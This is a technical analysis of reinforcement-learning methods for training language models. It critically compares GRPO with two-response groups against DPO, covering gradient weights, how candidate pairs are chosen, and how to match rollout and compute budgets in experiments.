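Wu and colleagues trained two mathematics models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They used two training sets of about 7,500 questions each: MATH, a set of competition problems, and a random subset of DAPO-Math-17k, a collection released with DAPO. They trained the DeepSeek model only on MATH. Every run made ten passes over its questions, so each 2-GRPO run generated about 0.15 million rollouts and each run with groups of sixteen (16-GRPO) generated about 1.2 million.

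2-GRPO offset its smaller groups with more prompts per update. It used 256 prompts with two responses each, while 16-GRPO used 32 prompts with sixteen each, so every update used 512 responses. If every prompt had a success rate of 0.5, an average update would contain 128 mixed pairs under 2-GRPO or 32 mixed groups under 16-GRPO. At a success rate of 0.1, it would contain 46 mixed pairs or 26 mixed groups, and at 0.02, about ten mixed pairs or nine mixed groups.

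Wu and colleagues justify the exchange with a lemma that the variance of an update is inversely proportional to the number of responses in it. The lemma treats the responses as independent, but GRPO scores each response against the others in its group. This adds noise, which is largest in small groups. Estimates by Gong and colleagues imply that the exchange increases noise on school mathematics but reduces it on converting numbers between bases.

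Each 2-GRPO update covered eight times as many prompts, so 2-GRPO made about 290 updates over the ten passes, compared with about 2,340 for 16-GRPO. To compensate, Wu and colleagues raised 2-GRPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from one millionth to eight millionths. The runs differed in group size, prompts per update, number of updates, learning rate and generation budget. 16-GRPO had the larger generation budget, which makes a near-tie more impressive for 2-GRPO. The effect of the learning rate is harder to judge, because 16-GRPO might also have done better with a higher one.

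The tests used five benchmarks: MATH-500, AMC 2023, Minerva Math, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem and reported Mean@32, the average accuracy of those answers, and Pass@32, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. The table averages Mean@32 over the five benchmarks.

| Model and training set | Before training | 2-GRPO | 16-GRPO | Training hours (2-GRPO / 16-GRPO) |
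|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO subset | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO subset | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 / 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that 2-GRPO reached 98.1% of 16-GRPO's average performance with 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% seems to combine both measures. On Mean@32 alone, 2-GRPO scored 38.3 points against 16-GRPO's 39.4, or 97.4%.

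Both percentages overstate how well 2-GRPO compares, because they count what the models could do before training. Training added 17.0 points on average with groups of sixteen and 15.9 with pairs, so 2-GRPO achieved 94% of the improvement. For the DeepSeek model, which started from a higher score, the figure was 85%. These shares of the improvement are still high, given that 2-GRPO used an eighth of the rollouts.

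### What the average hides

The shortfall was larger with the smaller models. On Mean@32, 2-GRPO scored lower in all fifteen comparisons using a 1.5-billion-parameter model, by an average of 1.5 points. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored higher in six of ten comparisons, though its average was still about a third of a point lower. The fifteen losses come from three training runs, so they are not independent, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be test noise alone.

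Some individual losses were much larger. After training on the DAPO subset, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.85 points lower on AMC 2023 with pairs than with groups of sixteen, and the smaller Qwen model scored 4.37 points lower. The largest gap was in Pass@32 on AIME 2025, where the DeepSeek model reached 46.79% with pairs and 56.36% with groups of sixteen. Wu and colleagues report this loss as 9.56 points. AIME 2025 has thirty problems, so the loss amounts to about three problems that the model no longer solved in any of 32 attempts.

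With pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model also made large gains in Pass@32, of 4.63 points on AIME 2025 when trained on MATH and 5.4 points on OlympiadBench when trained on the DAPO subset. Summed over all five benchmarks, Pass@32 was practically equal for the two group sizes. On AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark for most of these models, pairs did worse in four runs out of five. This is consistent with the concern that small groups explore hard problems too little, but thirty problems and five runs are too few to establish it.

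Wu and colleagues also ran groups of two, four, eight and sixteen on MATH for the same number of passes, without dividing by the standard deviation. All four sizes improved similarly. Rewards on the training questions rose with the total number of rollouts, but the runs with four and eight kept slightly less of their gains on the test questions than the run with two. The extra rollouts therefore helped the models fit the training set, but only part of that benefit carried over to the test questions.

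In a longer run on MATH, Wu and colleagues let 2-GRPO replace unanimous pairs with new samples, as DAPO does with unanimous groups. Replacement becomes more important as a model improves, since 82% of pairs are unanimous at a success rate of 0.9. With replacement, 2-GRPO overtook 16-GRPO on the test questions in less time. But 16-GRPO ran without replacement, and the replacements add rollouts, so the result does not isolate the effect of group size. They also report that 2-GRPO works for geometry problems with diagrams and for writing code, but they show learning curves for these tasks and no table of final scores.

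### Hard prompts and the total number of attempts

A pair will usually contain no correct answer to a hard prompt. Wu and colleagues respond that a run visits each prompt many times. Suppose that one run makes sixteen attempts in a single visit, and another makes two attempts on each of eight visits. Let p₀ be the success rate at the start and p_i the rate at visit i, counting from zero. The chances of finding at least one correct answer are

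$$P_{16} = 1 - (1-p_0)^{16}, \qquad P_{8\times 2} = 1 - \prod_{i=0}^{7}(1-p_i)^2$$

If the success rate never changes, the two are equal. If it never falls below p₀, the eight visits do at least as well, and they do better as soon as it rises. So the advantage of small groups on hard prompts depends on the model improving between visits. Wu and colleagues call this a common assumption, and it is reasonable on average. But GRPO provides no training signal on a prompt that the model has not yet solved, so any improvement has to come from training on other prompts. The model may not improve at all on a hard problem that has little in common with the rest of the training set.

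Wu and colleagues add that 2-GRPO updates the model more often, which would let it adapt sooner. But in their experiments, it updated the model one-eighth as often because each update covered more prompts.

The proposition also compares the two methods at equal numbers of attempts, but the experiments used unequal numbers. Over ten passes, 2-GRPO made 20 attempts at each question and 16-GRPO made 160. 2-GRPO would have needed eighty passes to make 160 attempts. At a constant success rate of 0.02, the chance of at least one correct answer is 33% with 20 attempts and 96% with 160. Reaching 96% with 20 attempts would require a success rate of about 15%.

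On very hard prompts, the number of mixed groups depends mainly on the total number of attempts. So if 2-GRPO missed any answers to such prompts in these experiments, it was mostly because of its smaller budget, and only slightly because of its smaller groups.

### Other tests of group size

Larger groups helped in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025). Lian trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Groups of four were clearly more accurate than groups of two, but groups of eight were only marginally more accurate than groups of four. With smaller groups, the objective fluctuated more and the model moved further from the reference model.

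Lian notes that larger groups required more compute per training step, which suggests that the runs with small groups did not use extra prompts to compensate. If so, going from two to four responses also doubled the amount of generated text used for each update. This alone could explain much of the disagreement with Wu and colleagues, who kept that amount constant.

Lian's results show a large gain followed by a marginal one as groups grow, as one would expect from a task of medium difficulty with a fixed number of prompts per update. At a success rate of 0.3, groups of two, four and eight contain both successes and failures 42%, 75% and 94% of the time, so the first doubling adds more than the second. At 0.02, the shares are 4%, 8% and 15%, and the second doubling should help about as much as the first.

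Lian found that using two responses per prompt did especially badly with DAPO when the objective had no penalty for moving away from the reference model. The gradients grew much larger, the model moved far from its starting point, and its answers became shorter. Lian suggests a stronger penalty to counter the noise of small groups, but in the GRPO runs the best penalty coefficients were 0.0075 and 0.01, and 0.04 reduced accuracy considerably. If someone shrinks the group without adjusting the penalty, the learning rate or the number of prompts, poor results may come more from unstable training than from the small group itself.

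*QLPO* compares GRPO baselines trained with eight and sixteen responses per prompt. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 58.4% over five benchmarks after training with eight and 58.2% with sixteen, and training with sixteen took 2.13 times as long. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 43.0% with eight and 43.3% with sixteen, which took 1.74 times as long. Training with eight had raised the two models' accuracy by 5.9 and 5.7 points, so group size could have made a noticeable difference. Doubling it to sixteen changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points and made the models' answers 19% and 11% longer.

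Task difficulty could explain some of the disagreement between these findings. If the number of prompts stays the same, larger groups soon stop adding usable prompts on tasks of medium difficulty but continue to add them on hard ones. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, using pairs instead of larger groups lowered the two Qwen models' Mean@32 by an average of 0.2 points after training on MATH and 1.6 points after training on the DAPO subset, whose problems are generally harder. This evidence is suggestive at best because they ran each setting only once.

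The choice of measure may matter as much. Cheng and colleagues found that, on hard problems, larger groups improved the chance of solving a problem at least once but did not improve average reward.

Together, the tests suggest that using more than eight responses per prompt adds little average accuracy on mathematics of medium difficulty, and that even two can come close if the run adds prompts to compensate. This limits how much of a GRPO lead can come from large groups as such, but is weaker evidence about the total budget. Each question in Wu and colleagues' 2-GRPO runs received 20 new responses over the ten passes, for 150,000 rollouts in all. Offline DPO with one sampled pair per question would have generated 15,000, all from the starting model. The success of 2-GRPO is therefore no evidence that two samples per prompt give a DPO run enough responses, or responses from a recent enough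 model.

### What still separates 2-GRPO from DPO

Even with the same fresh pair in hand, 2-GRPO and DPO take different steps. Let y₊ be the correct response and y₋ the incorrect one, and let v₊ and v₋ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. On the first update after sampling, the steps are

$$g_{\text{2-GRPO}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{v_+}{|y_+|} - \frac{v_-}{|y_-|}\right), \qquad g_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,(v_+ - v_-), \qquad \Delta = \beta \log\frac{q(y_+)}{q(y_-)}$$

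As before, q is a response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model, σ is the logistic function, and |y| is the response's length in tokens.

DPO's weight depends on how far the model has already learned the pair. At the start of training, Δ is zero and the weight is β/2. If β is 0.1 and the model has since raised the log of the ratio in Δ to 20, then Δ is 2 and the weight is about a quarter of its starting value. If the model has moved equally far in the wrong direction, the weight is about 1.8 times its starting value. 2-GRPO gives every mixed pair the same weight, but as the model masters a prompt, it produces fewer incorrect responses, so mixed pairs become rare and the prompt contributes less to training. DPO on a fixed set of pairs lacks this effect because it reuses the same incorrect responses on every pass.

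The two methods also measure change from different starting points. DPO compares the model with a reference that normally stays fixed, so Δ accumulates over the whole run. GRPO's ratio ρ compares the model with the version that generated the current batch, so it returns to 1 with each new batch. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model is optional in GRPO.

Clipping starts to matter when a run makes several updates on the same batch. In Wu and colleagues' runs, the objective stopped rewarding increases in the probability of a correct response's token once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passed 1.28. It stopped rewarding decreases for an incorrect response's token once that ratio fell below 0.8. DPO's weight applies to the whole response and declines smoothly, without a cut-off.

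Length normalisation changes the direction of the step as well as its size. If the correct response has 100 tokens and the incorrect one 1,000, GRPO gives each token of the correct response ten times as much weight as each token of the incorrect one. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens with equal weight, so the long incorrect response can dominate the step in a way that length normalisation prevents.

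A trainer could remove all these differences. If a DPO run samples new pairs for every update and resets the reference to the current model each time, Δ is always zero and every pair gets the weight β/2. If 2-GRPO skips the division by length and makes one update per batch, its step for every mixed pair is ½(v₊ − v₋). The two methods' steps then differ only by the constant factor β. In this restricted case, the subtitle of Wu and colleagues' paper, "GRPO is secretly DPO", is literally true. Ordinary runs of either method do not meet these conditions.

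### The same pairs with different weights

Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, extend the equivalence to groups of any size. They train a language model that plans and uses tools over several turns, and they want to justify using a DPO-style loss in place of GRPO. Their theorem assumes right-or-wrong rewards, mixed groups and no clipping, and it treats each response as a whole. If k of the G responses are correct, the group contains k(G − k) pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, and GRPO's step is

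$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G\sqrt{k(G-k)}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{incorrect}}(v_i - v_j)$$

The proof mainly uses the fact that the average difference over all pairs equals the difference between the two averages. DPO's step is a sum of the same differences v_i − v_j, with each pair weighted by βσ(−Δ). Both methods use positive weights, so neither ever favours the incorrect response in a pair over the correct one.

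Truong and colleagues conclude that DPO preserves GRPO's direction of optimisation. This is right for a single pair, but a sum over many pairs can point in a different direction when the weights change, even if they all stay positive. Suppose one pair would raise a parameter by 1 and another would lower it by 1. The parameter rises if their weights are 2 and 1, but falls if the weights are 1 and 2.

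Truong and colleagues also say that DPO avoids repeated sampling from the current model, but their own method generates four rollouts per query from that model and pairs the best with the worst. Despite the shared pairs, plain DPO on whole rollouts scored 8 to 16 points below a multi-turn version of GRPO on four benchmarks of search, tool use and mathematics. Their method overtook GRPO only after they added comparisons between intermediate steps. The theorem allows such a gap because it does not fix the weights.

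Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derive the same pairwise form with the clipping left in. They note that all pairs within a group share one weight and say that it can be omitted. Omitting it is harmless within a group but changes the balance between groups, because the weight depends on how many responses were correct. In a group of eight, each pair gets a weight of 0.031 if four responses are correct and 0.047 if only one is, so the group's total weight is 0.5 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. With equal weights, the totals would be proportional to the number of pairs, 16 against 7, and mixed groups with few successes would lose influence.

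In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) uses this kind of dependence to argue that GRPO and DPO are different objectives. Gaikwad wrote an algorithm that tries to reduce a preference-training method to a standard form. Methods with the same form agree on which responses are better, though they may still train differently. Ten of 33 methods, including DPO, reduced to the same form. GRPO did not reduce to any standard form, because such a form requires that the weight of a pair not depend on which other responses are present, and in GRPO it does.

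Gaikwad's counterexample has four responses to one prompt, a, b, c and d, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only a and b, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so their advantages are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. With all four responses, the mean is 0.425 and the standard deviation is 0.438, so the advantages of a and b are +1.31 and +0.40, a gap of 0.91. (Gaikwad rounds the standard deviation to 0.45 and gets 0.89.) The gap is less than half as large, even though the rewards for a and b are the same. GRPO also reinforces b in the larger group, whereas it would suppress b in the smaller one.

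The sign can change only if rewards are graded. With right-or-wrong rewards, a correct response in a mixed group is always above the mean and an incorrect one is always below it, so only the weights can vary. The counterexample is therefore compatible with the theorem of Truong and colleagues, which allows the weights of the pairs to differ between the methods. Gaikwad shows that GRPO's weights depend on something that DPO's do not.

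The gap changes because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, the advantages of a and b are +0.2 and −0.2 in the group of two, and +0.575 and +0.175 in the group of four. The gap is 0.4 in both groups, although b's advantage still changes sign. The objection does not apply to 2-GRPO, because a group of two has no other responses that could alter the weight of the pair.

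## How can the number of samples be made equal?

DPO and GRPO can train on the same number of prompts but very different numbers of responses. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained DPO on about 1,200 ready-made preference pairs and GRPO on about 15% of the GSM8K training questions, so that both had a similar number of examples. But the number of responses remained unequal, because each DPO example came with two finished responses, whereas GRPO generates a new group of responses each time it trains on a question.

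There are four main ways to equalise the number of rollouts. The examples below use the earlier figures of 10,000 prompts, three passes and a GRPO group size of 16, which give 480,000 rollouts.

### A candidate pool as large as GRPO's group

One option is to raise DPO's candidate pool to GRPO's group size. If that size is sixteen, the model generates sixteen responses to each prompt under either method, and a program or reward model scores them all. For DPO, the trainer then picks one pair from the sixteen.

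If DPO draws as many responses as GRPO each time it visits a prompt, both methods have the same number of chances per visit to find a rare correct answer. DPO matches GRPO's total for the run only if it also draws new pools of responses on all three passes. Its responses are as fresh as GRPO's only if it draws each pool from the current model just before using it. Even then, GRPO's loss uses eight times as many responses as DPO's.

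If DPO matches GRPO when its pool grows from two candidates to sixteen, the extra candidates can explain GRPO's earlier lead. If GRPO still does better than a DPO run whose candidates were generated as recently as GRPO's, the cause could be GRPO's loss, the larger amount of text used to compute that loss, or a poor rule for choosing DPO's pairs.

### GRPO with two rollouts

The trainer can instead reduce GRPO's group size to two and sample two responses per prompt for DPO. Both methods then train on a prompt only when exactly one of the two responses is correct. This comparison is reasonable because Wu and colleagues found that GRPO with groups of two keeps most of the benefit of larger groups.

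DPO has to draw new pairs on every pass here too, or it will generate only a third as many rollouts as GRPO. It also has to sample its own pairs instead of taking them from a prepared dataset. A prepared dataset supplies a usable pair for every prompt, but at a success rate of 0.1, only 18% of 2-GRPO's groups contain one correct and one incorrect answer. With the dataset, DPO would therefore learn from more than five times as many prompts on each pass.

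With these precautions, the comparison tests the two losses on fresh pairs. It can't show how DPO compares with ordinary GRPO, which averages over more responses. If 2-GRPO does worse, the cause may be the small group or a learning rate that suited larger groups.

### One total for the whole run

A trainer can also fix the total number of rollouts and let each method divide it differently. The total is the number of distinct prompts times the number of passes times the number of responses per prompt in each pass. GRPO might divide its 480,000 rollouts as 10,000 × 3 × 16. With eight responses instead of 16, DPO could make six passes over the same prompts or three passes over 20,000 prompts.

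The best way to divide the samples into pools may differ between the methods. Small pools usually yield more mixed pairs for the same total, and DPO may use only two responses from a large pool while GRPO uses them all. Researchers should therefore put the same effort into tuning the division for each method.

Someone with a fixed generation budget can use the result to choose a method. It is less useful for comparing the losses, because the number of prompts, the number of updates and the freshness of the responses can all differ. *Is it RL or Data?* matched the totals of GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning on two training sets, and GRPO was ahead on both, as it was in the main comparison. But fine-tuning used responses sampled before training, so freshness could explain some of that lead. The two matched comparisons were also post hoc, which makes them weaker evidence than a planned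 test.

### The same stored groups

The strictest match uses one set of responses for both methods. The starting model generates sixteen responses to each prompt, and the trainer scores and stores them. One copy of the model then trains with DPO on pairs from these groups of sixteen, and another trains with GRPO on the full groups. Both runs use the same prompts, scores and 160,000 responses, however many passes they make over the data.

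GRPO's data becomes stale when it trains repeatedly on stored groups of responses. The clipping in its loss compares each token's current probability with its probability at generation, which stays fixed for stored groups. Suppose that the starting model gave a token in a correct response a probability of 0.5, and that ε is 0.2. GRPO stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.6, on this pass and every later one. In online training, a new batch would start from 0.6 and allow an increase to 0.72. Stored groups therefore tend to keep GRPO near the starting model, while DPO can keep widening the gap between two responses, though the pair's weight in the gradient declines as the gap grows. Removing the clipping would remove this limit on GRPO but would also change the loss being tested.

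Lanchantin and colleagues trained GRPO only on responses from the current model, for a theoretical reason, and left the use of older responses to future work. PPO can reuse responses from a slightly older version of the model because it corrects for their age token by token. The proof that this works relies on a separate advantage for each token. GRPO gives a whole response one advantage, so the proof does not apply to GRPO.

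Regenerating the groups during training would give the two runs different data, because the DPO and GRPO models differ after the first update and answer the same prompt differently. Stored groups keep the data identical, so they can show which loss trains a better model on a fixed set of responses. But a DPO win would be weak evidence against GRPO as people normally use it, with fresh responses.

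### Turning a pool into pairs

When DPO has more than two candidates, the trainer needs a rule for pairing them. Suppose a model generates eight responses to a math problem, and a program and a reward model each score all eight.

| Response | Answer | Reward-model score | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 9 | complete solution |
| B | correct | 7 | solution that skips steps |
| C | correct | 4 | bare answer |
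| D | incorrect | 8 | complete solution with one arithmetic slip |
| E | incorrect | 6 | wrong method, clearly explained |
| F | incorrect | 5 | good start, then a guess |
| G | incorrect | 3 | misreads the problem |
| H | incorrect | 1 | repeats one sentence |

If DPO uses the samples with the highest and lowest reward-model scores, it pairs A with H. The model then learns to prefer a solution over meaningless repetition, which it may hardly need to learn, and it learns nothing from D's arithmetic error.

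Pairing a random correct response with a random incorrect one makes each of the fifteen possible pairs equally likely. D is the rejected response one time in five. If the trainer draws C and D, DPO trains the model to prefer a bare correct answer to a full solution with a slip, although the reward model ranks them the other way. When the only scores are 1 and 0, all correct responses tie for best and all incorrect ones tie for worst, so pairing the best with the worst and breaking ties at random is equivalent to this random pairing.

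The third rule uses all fifteen pairs and averages their DPO losses, which Lanchantin and colleagues call GroupDPO. At the first update, when the model still equals its reference, the step is

$$g_{\text{GroupDPO}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\bar v_{+} - \bar v_{-}\right)$$

As before, v̄₊ and v̄₋ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect responses. Each of the three correct responses gets a third of the upward push, and each of the five incorrect ones gets a fifth of the downward push. Without length normalisation, GRPO's first step on this group is 0.48(v̄₊ − v̄₋), which has the same direction as GroupDPO's. The two methods still weight prompts differently, because GRPO's multiplier depends on the share of correct responses, while GroupDPO uses β/2 for every mixed pool.

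If the trainer draws a new random pair each time it visits a pool, its average step on that pool equals GroupDPO's step, so using all pairs only removes noise. This fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that GroupDPO changed performance little. But if the trainer draws one pair and keeps it, the other six responses never affect training.

Pairing the best response with the worst is different because the pair changes with the size of the pool. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five each lie on average 1.2 standard deviations from the mean, those of sixteen 1.8, and those of 200 about 2.7. Enlarging DPO's pool to match GRPO's group therefore also gives DPO more extreme pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that pairing best with worst stopped helping or did harm as pools grew, and that rejecting a response about two standard deviations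 below the mean worked better. Their practical rule pairs the best of the whole pool with the worst of five random candidates. They use the worst of five to approximate the two-standard-deviation point, though under a normal distribution it is usually much closer to the mean. The rule does keep the rejected response equally extreme as the pool grows.

Practical recipes add further filters. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) sampled four responses per prompt, scored them with a judge model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. If several responses tied for lowest, it kept up to two as rejected responses for the same chosen one. It also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to avoid teaching a preference for length. If a comparison doesn't report such rules, readers can't tell whether DPO did worse because of its loss function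 or because of how its pairs were chosen.

### Sampling and DPO's optimum

One might hope that the choice of pairs affects only how fast DPO learns, and that enough data would lead to the same model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that this holds only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Let P_ij be the true probability that judges prefer response i to response j, Q_ij the probability that the trained model implies, and μ_j the probability of sampling response j. At DPO's optimum, every response i satisfies

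$$\sum_j \mu_j\,(P_{ij} - Q_{ij}) = 0, \qquad Q_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{q(y_i)}{q(y_j)}\right)$$

DPO matches each response's average win rate against the sampled responses, but it may get individual comparisons wrong. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, DPO can match every comparison at once, and the sampling probabilities no longer affect the result.

Suppose that judges prefer X to Y 90% of the time and Y to Z 90% of the time, but X to Z only 60% of the time. Given the first two preferences, the Bradley–Terry model would require the third to be 98.8%. DPO learns the 90% preference for X over Y if nearly all samples are X or Y, but a preference of only about 58% if nearly all samples are Y or Z in equal numbers. More comparisons from the same sampler would not correct the 58% estimate.

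Right-or-wrong grading also violates the Bradley–Terry condition. A correct response always beats an incorrect one under this grading, whereas the Bradley–Terry model always gives the weaker response a nonzero probability of winning. DPO's loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows, so the result also depends on when training stops.

Chen and colleagues also show that small shifts towards more uniform sampling, or towards the response the model ranks lowest, make DPO's solution less concentrated on its top responses. This result holds for a weighted average of the gaps between responses, but not necessarily for every pair. It also assumes that the trainer draws both responses independently from one distribution. Pairing a random correct response with a random incorrect one comes close to meeting that assumption, but pairing the best response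 with the worst does not, because it selects both from the extremes of one pool. The theory is therefore a reason to report the rule for choosing pairs, but it can't be used to predict which rule will score best.

A DPO run that matches GRPO's freshness by continually sampling from the current model may also keep resetting its reference to that model. For a related method, Identity Preference Optimization, Chen and colleagues prove that constant resetting under consistently ranked preferences drives the model towards a single response. They find similar behaviour for DPO, though their experiments simulate choices among four responses instead of training a language model. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics, however, online DPO was more prone to collapse into very short answers with a fixed reference, and they updated the reference in their main runs. A matched comparison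 should report how the reference is updated, along with the number of rollouts.

### Discarded and repeated samples

Every response should count towards the budget once the model has generated it, because nobody can know that a group is unanimous before generating and scoring it. If a run replaces unanimous groups until it gets a mixed one, and each prompt has success rate p, the average number of rollouts per mixed group is

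$$\frac{G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

*Prism-GRPO* (2026) gives this formula in work on training robot-control models. At p = 0.1, it comes to 14.0 rollouts for a group of eight and 11.6 for a group of four. A log that counts only the groups used in the loss would show 8 and 4. Bay and Yearick note that the discarded share can also rise during training, as more prompts become all-correct. The count should therefore cover the whole run, since a sample from early in training would be too low.

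A method can generate far more responses than it uses in the loss. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws twelve times as many prompts as an update needs and generates sixteen responses to each. That makes 192 responses for each prompt the update needs, and at most sixteen of them enter the loss. *ReToolSQL* notes that filtering before the training pass saves compute, but the saving is in training, not generation. Likewise, in DPO, a prompt with four candidates counts as four rollouts even if a length filter then removes its pair.

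Some methods keep sampling responses to the same prompt. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that generating one response at a time until there is both a success and a failure takes an expected 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 responses, where p is the probability of success. This is about 10 responses at p = 0.1 and 50 at p = 0.02. The paper also warns that the "steps" reported for such runs are usually learning steps, and that there can be, for example, five times as many sampling steps. The sample count for these runs should include every attempt up to the stopping point, and DPO and GRPO should have the same limit on attempts. Otherwise one method can obtain more mixed prompts from the same nominal group size.

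The stopping rule also affects what GRPO learns, so two runs with equal sample counts but different stopping rules are not equivalent. *GDEPO* (2026), a method for proving theorems, resamples a problem until it finds a correct proof or reaches a limit, such as three rounds. If a run sampled one response at a time and stopped at the first success, the mean reward of its groups would average 0.26 when the true success rate is p = 0.1. GRPO's baseline would then be, on average, more than twice the true success rate, which would give the correct response a smaller advantage.

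*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) also samples in stages and stops once it has a correct response. If none appears, it replaces one incorrect response with an earlier correct response to the same prompt, when one is available. A reused response should count once, when the model first generates it, because reuse requires no new generation. Reused responses are less fresh than new ones, so the report of the run should also state how many were used.

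### Budgets that adapt to difficulty

A run can keep its total number of rollouts fixed and still give some prompts more than others. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allocates GRPO rollouts one at a time among the prompts in a batch. After n attempts with s successes, the method estimates a prompt's success rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2), then looks up the best prompt to sample next in a table computed before training. The default aim is to maximize the smallest reward variance in the batch, which directs rollouts to prompts that have so far produced only successes or only failures. In the paper's illustration, four prompts share sixteen rollouts. Two prompts produce mixed results after two rollouts each and get no more, while the other two receive five and seven.

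The method improved accuracy in all 42 comparisons with uniform allocation, by 0.15 to 11.2 points. The comparisons covered three versions of GRPO and 14 combinations of model and dataset. For ordinary GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on MATH rose from 42.6% to 48.6%. In Lanchantin and colleagues' tests of a Llama model of that size, offline DPO and GRPO differed by 4.4 points on Math500. The setups differ, but better allocation alone can evidently produce a gap that large. With B prompts and N rollouts per update, the size of the exact table grows as N to the power 2B, so it is practical only for small batches.

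For adaptive runs, the count should be the total number of rollouts actually generated, since an average group size doesn't show how the run used them. If GRPO may move rollouts to harder prompts, DPO should have the same freedom. Otherwise, the benefit of allocation will look like a benefit of GRPO's loss. DPO can easily use adaptive sampling, as in *BEACON* (2025), where a DPO run draws three candidates per prompt, scores them, and then decides whether to draw more, up to sixteen. The average number of candidates tends to fall in later rounds, so recording this run as "n = 16" would overstate its budget.

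### Scores, labels and other models' responses

Scores need to be counted separately from samples. A program can check sixteen answers with almost no computation, but a reward model or a judge has to process every response, so the computation grows with the number of responses. The judge in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* was gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion parameters, so making one pair from four candidates took at least four evaluations by a large model.

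The number of human comparisons also grows with the pool of responses. A person needs one comparison to rank two responses, but at least 22 to find the best and worst of sixteen, even if the judgments are consistent. Comparing every pair among the sixteen would take 120. The count should therefore include human judgments as well as labelled prompts. If GRPO uses a reward model trained on human preferences, GRPO's count should include those preferences too, because DPO could have learned from them directly.

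Responses from another model should appear in a separate column, with the name of that model. *DCRM* (2025) distinguishes preference datasets whose two responses come from the model in training from those that draw on different models or people, such as UltraFeedback. In some of the latter, the stronger model's response is always assumed to be better. A DPO run can use a dataset from other sources without new rollouts, but someone still had to generate the responses. The dataset may also contain correct answers that the model in training would not find in thousands of attempts. Leaving these responses out of the count favours DPO, while counting them as ordinary rollouts hides the fact that they came from another model. To compare the losses, both methods should learn from responses by the model in training.

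With these counts in hand, the choice of design depends on the question.

| Design | Made equal | Still unequal | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO pool equals GRPO group, sampled once | Candidates per prompt on one pass | Total rollouts, freshness, text in the loss | How much does DPO gain from more candidates? |
| DPO pool equals GRPO group, redrawn from the current model at every visit | Total rollouts and freshness | Text in the loss, unless DPO uses all pairs | Does GRPO keep its lead when DPO has as many fresh responses? |
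| 2-GRPO against DPO with newly sampled pairs | Rollouts per visit, total and freshness | Weights on pairs, length normalisation | Which loss learns more from fresh pairs? |
| Fixed total for the run | Total rollouts | Prompts, passes, updates, freshness | Which method makes better use of a given generation budget? |
| Same stored groups | Prompts, responses and scores | Text in the loss, effect of clipping on old responses | Which loss learns more from a fixed archive? |

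## How can computation or time be made equal?

A GRPO run and a DPO run can generate the same number of responses but use very different amounts of computation. Training on a response takes about three times as much computation as generating it, and DPO trains on only two responses from its pool. A method can even generate fewer responses than another and use more computation. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that scores randomly altered copies of a model and moves the model towards the better ones without computing gradients. Evolution strategies generated 90,000 responses and GRPO only 19,200, but GRPO used about 1.3 times as much computation.

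### Operations per response

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, a floating-point operation such as one addition or one multiplication. Let N be the number of parameters in the model and L the number of tokens in a response. For each token, the model uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which gives these approximations:

- Generating the response takes 2NL FLOPs.
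- Calculating its probability under a reference model of the same size takes another 2NL.
- Training on it takes 6NL, made up of 2NL for a forward pass and 4NL for the backward pass that computes the gradient.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the three for GRPO and gets 10NL per response, or 8NL if the run has no reference model. For a GRPO group of G responses and a DPO pool of n candidates, the cost per prompt is then

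$$\text{GRPO: } 10\,G\,NL \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } (2n + 16)\,NL$$

DPO's 16NL covers the reference and training passes on its two chosen responses.

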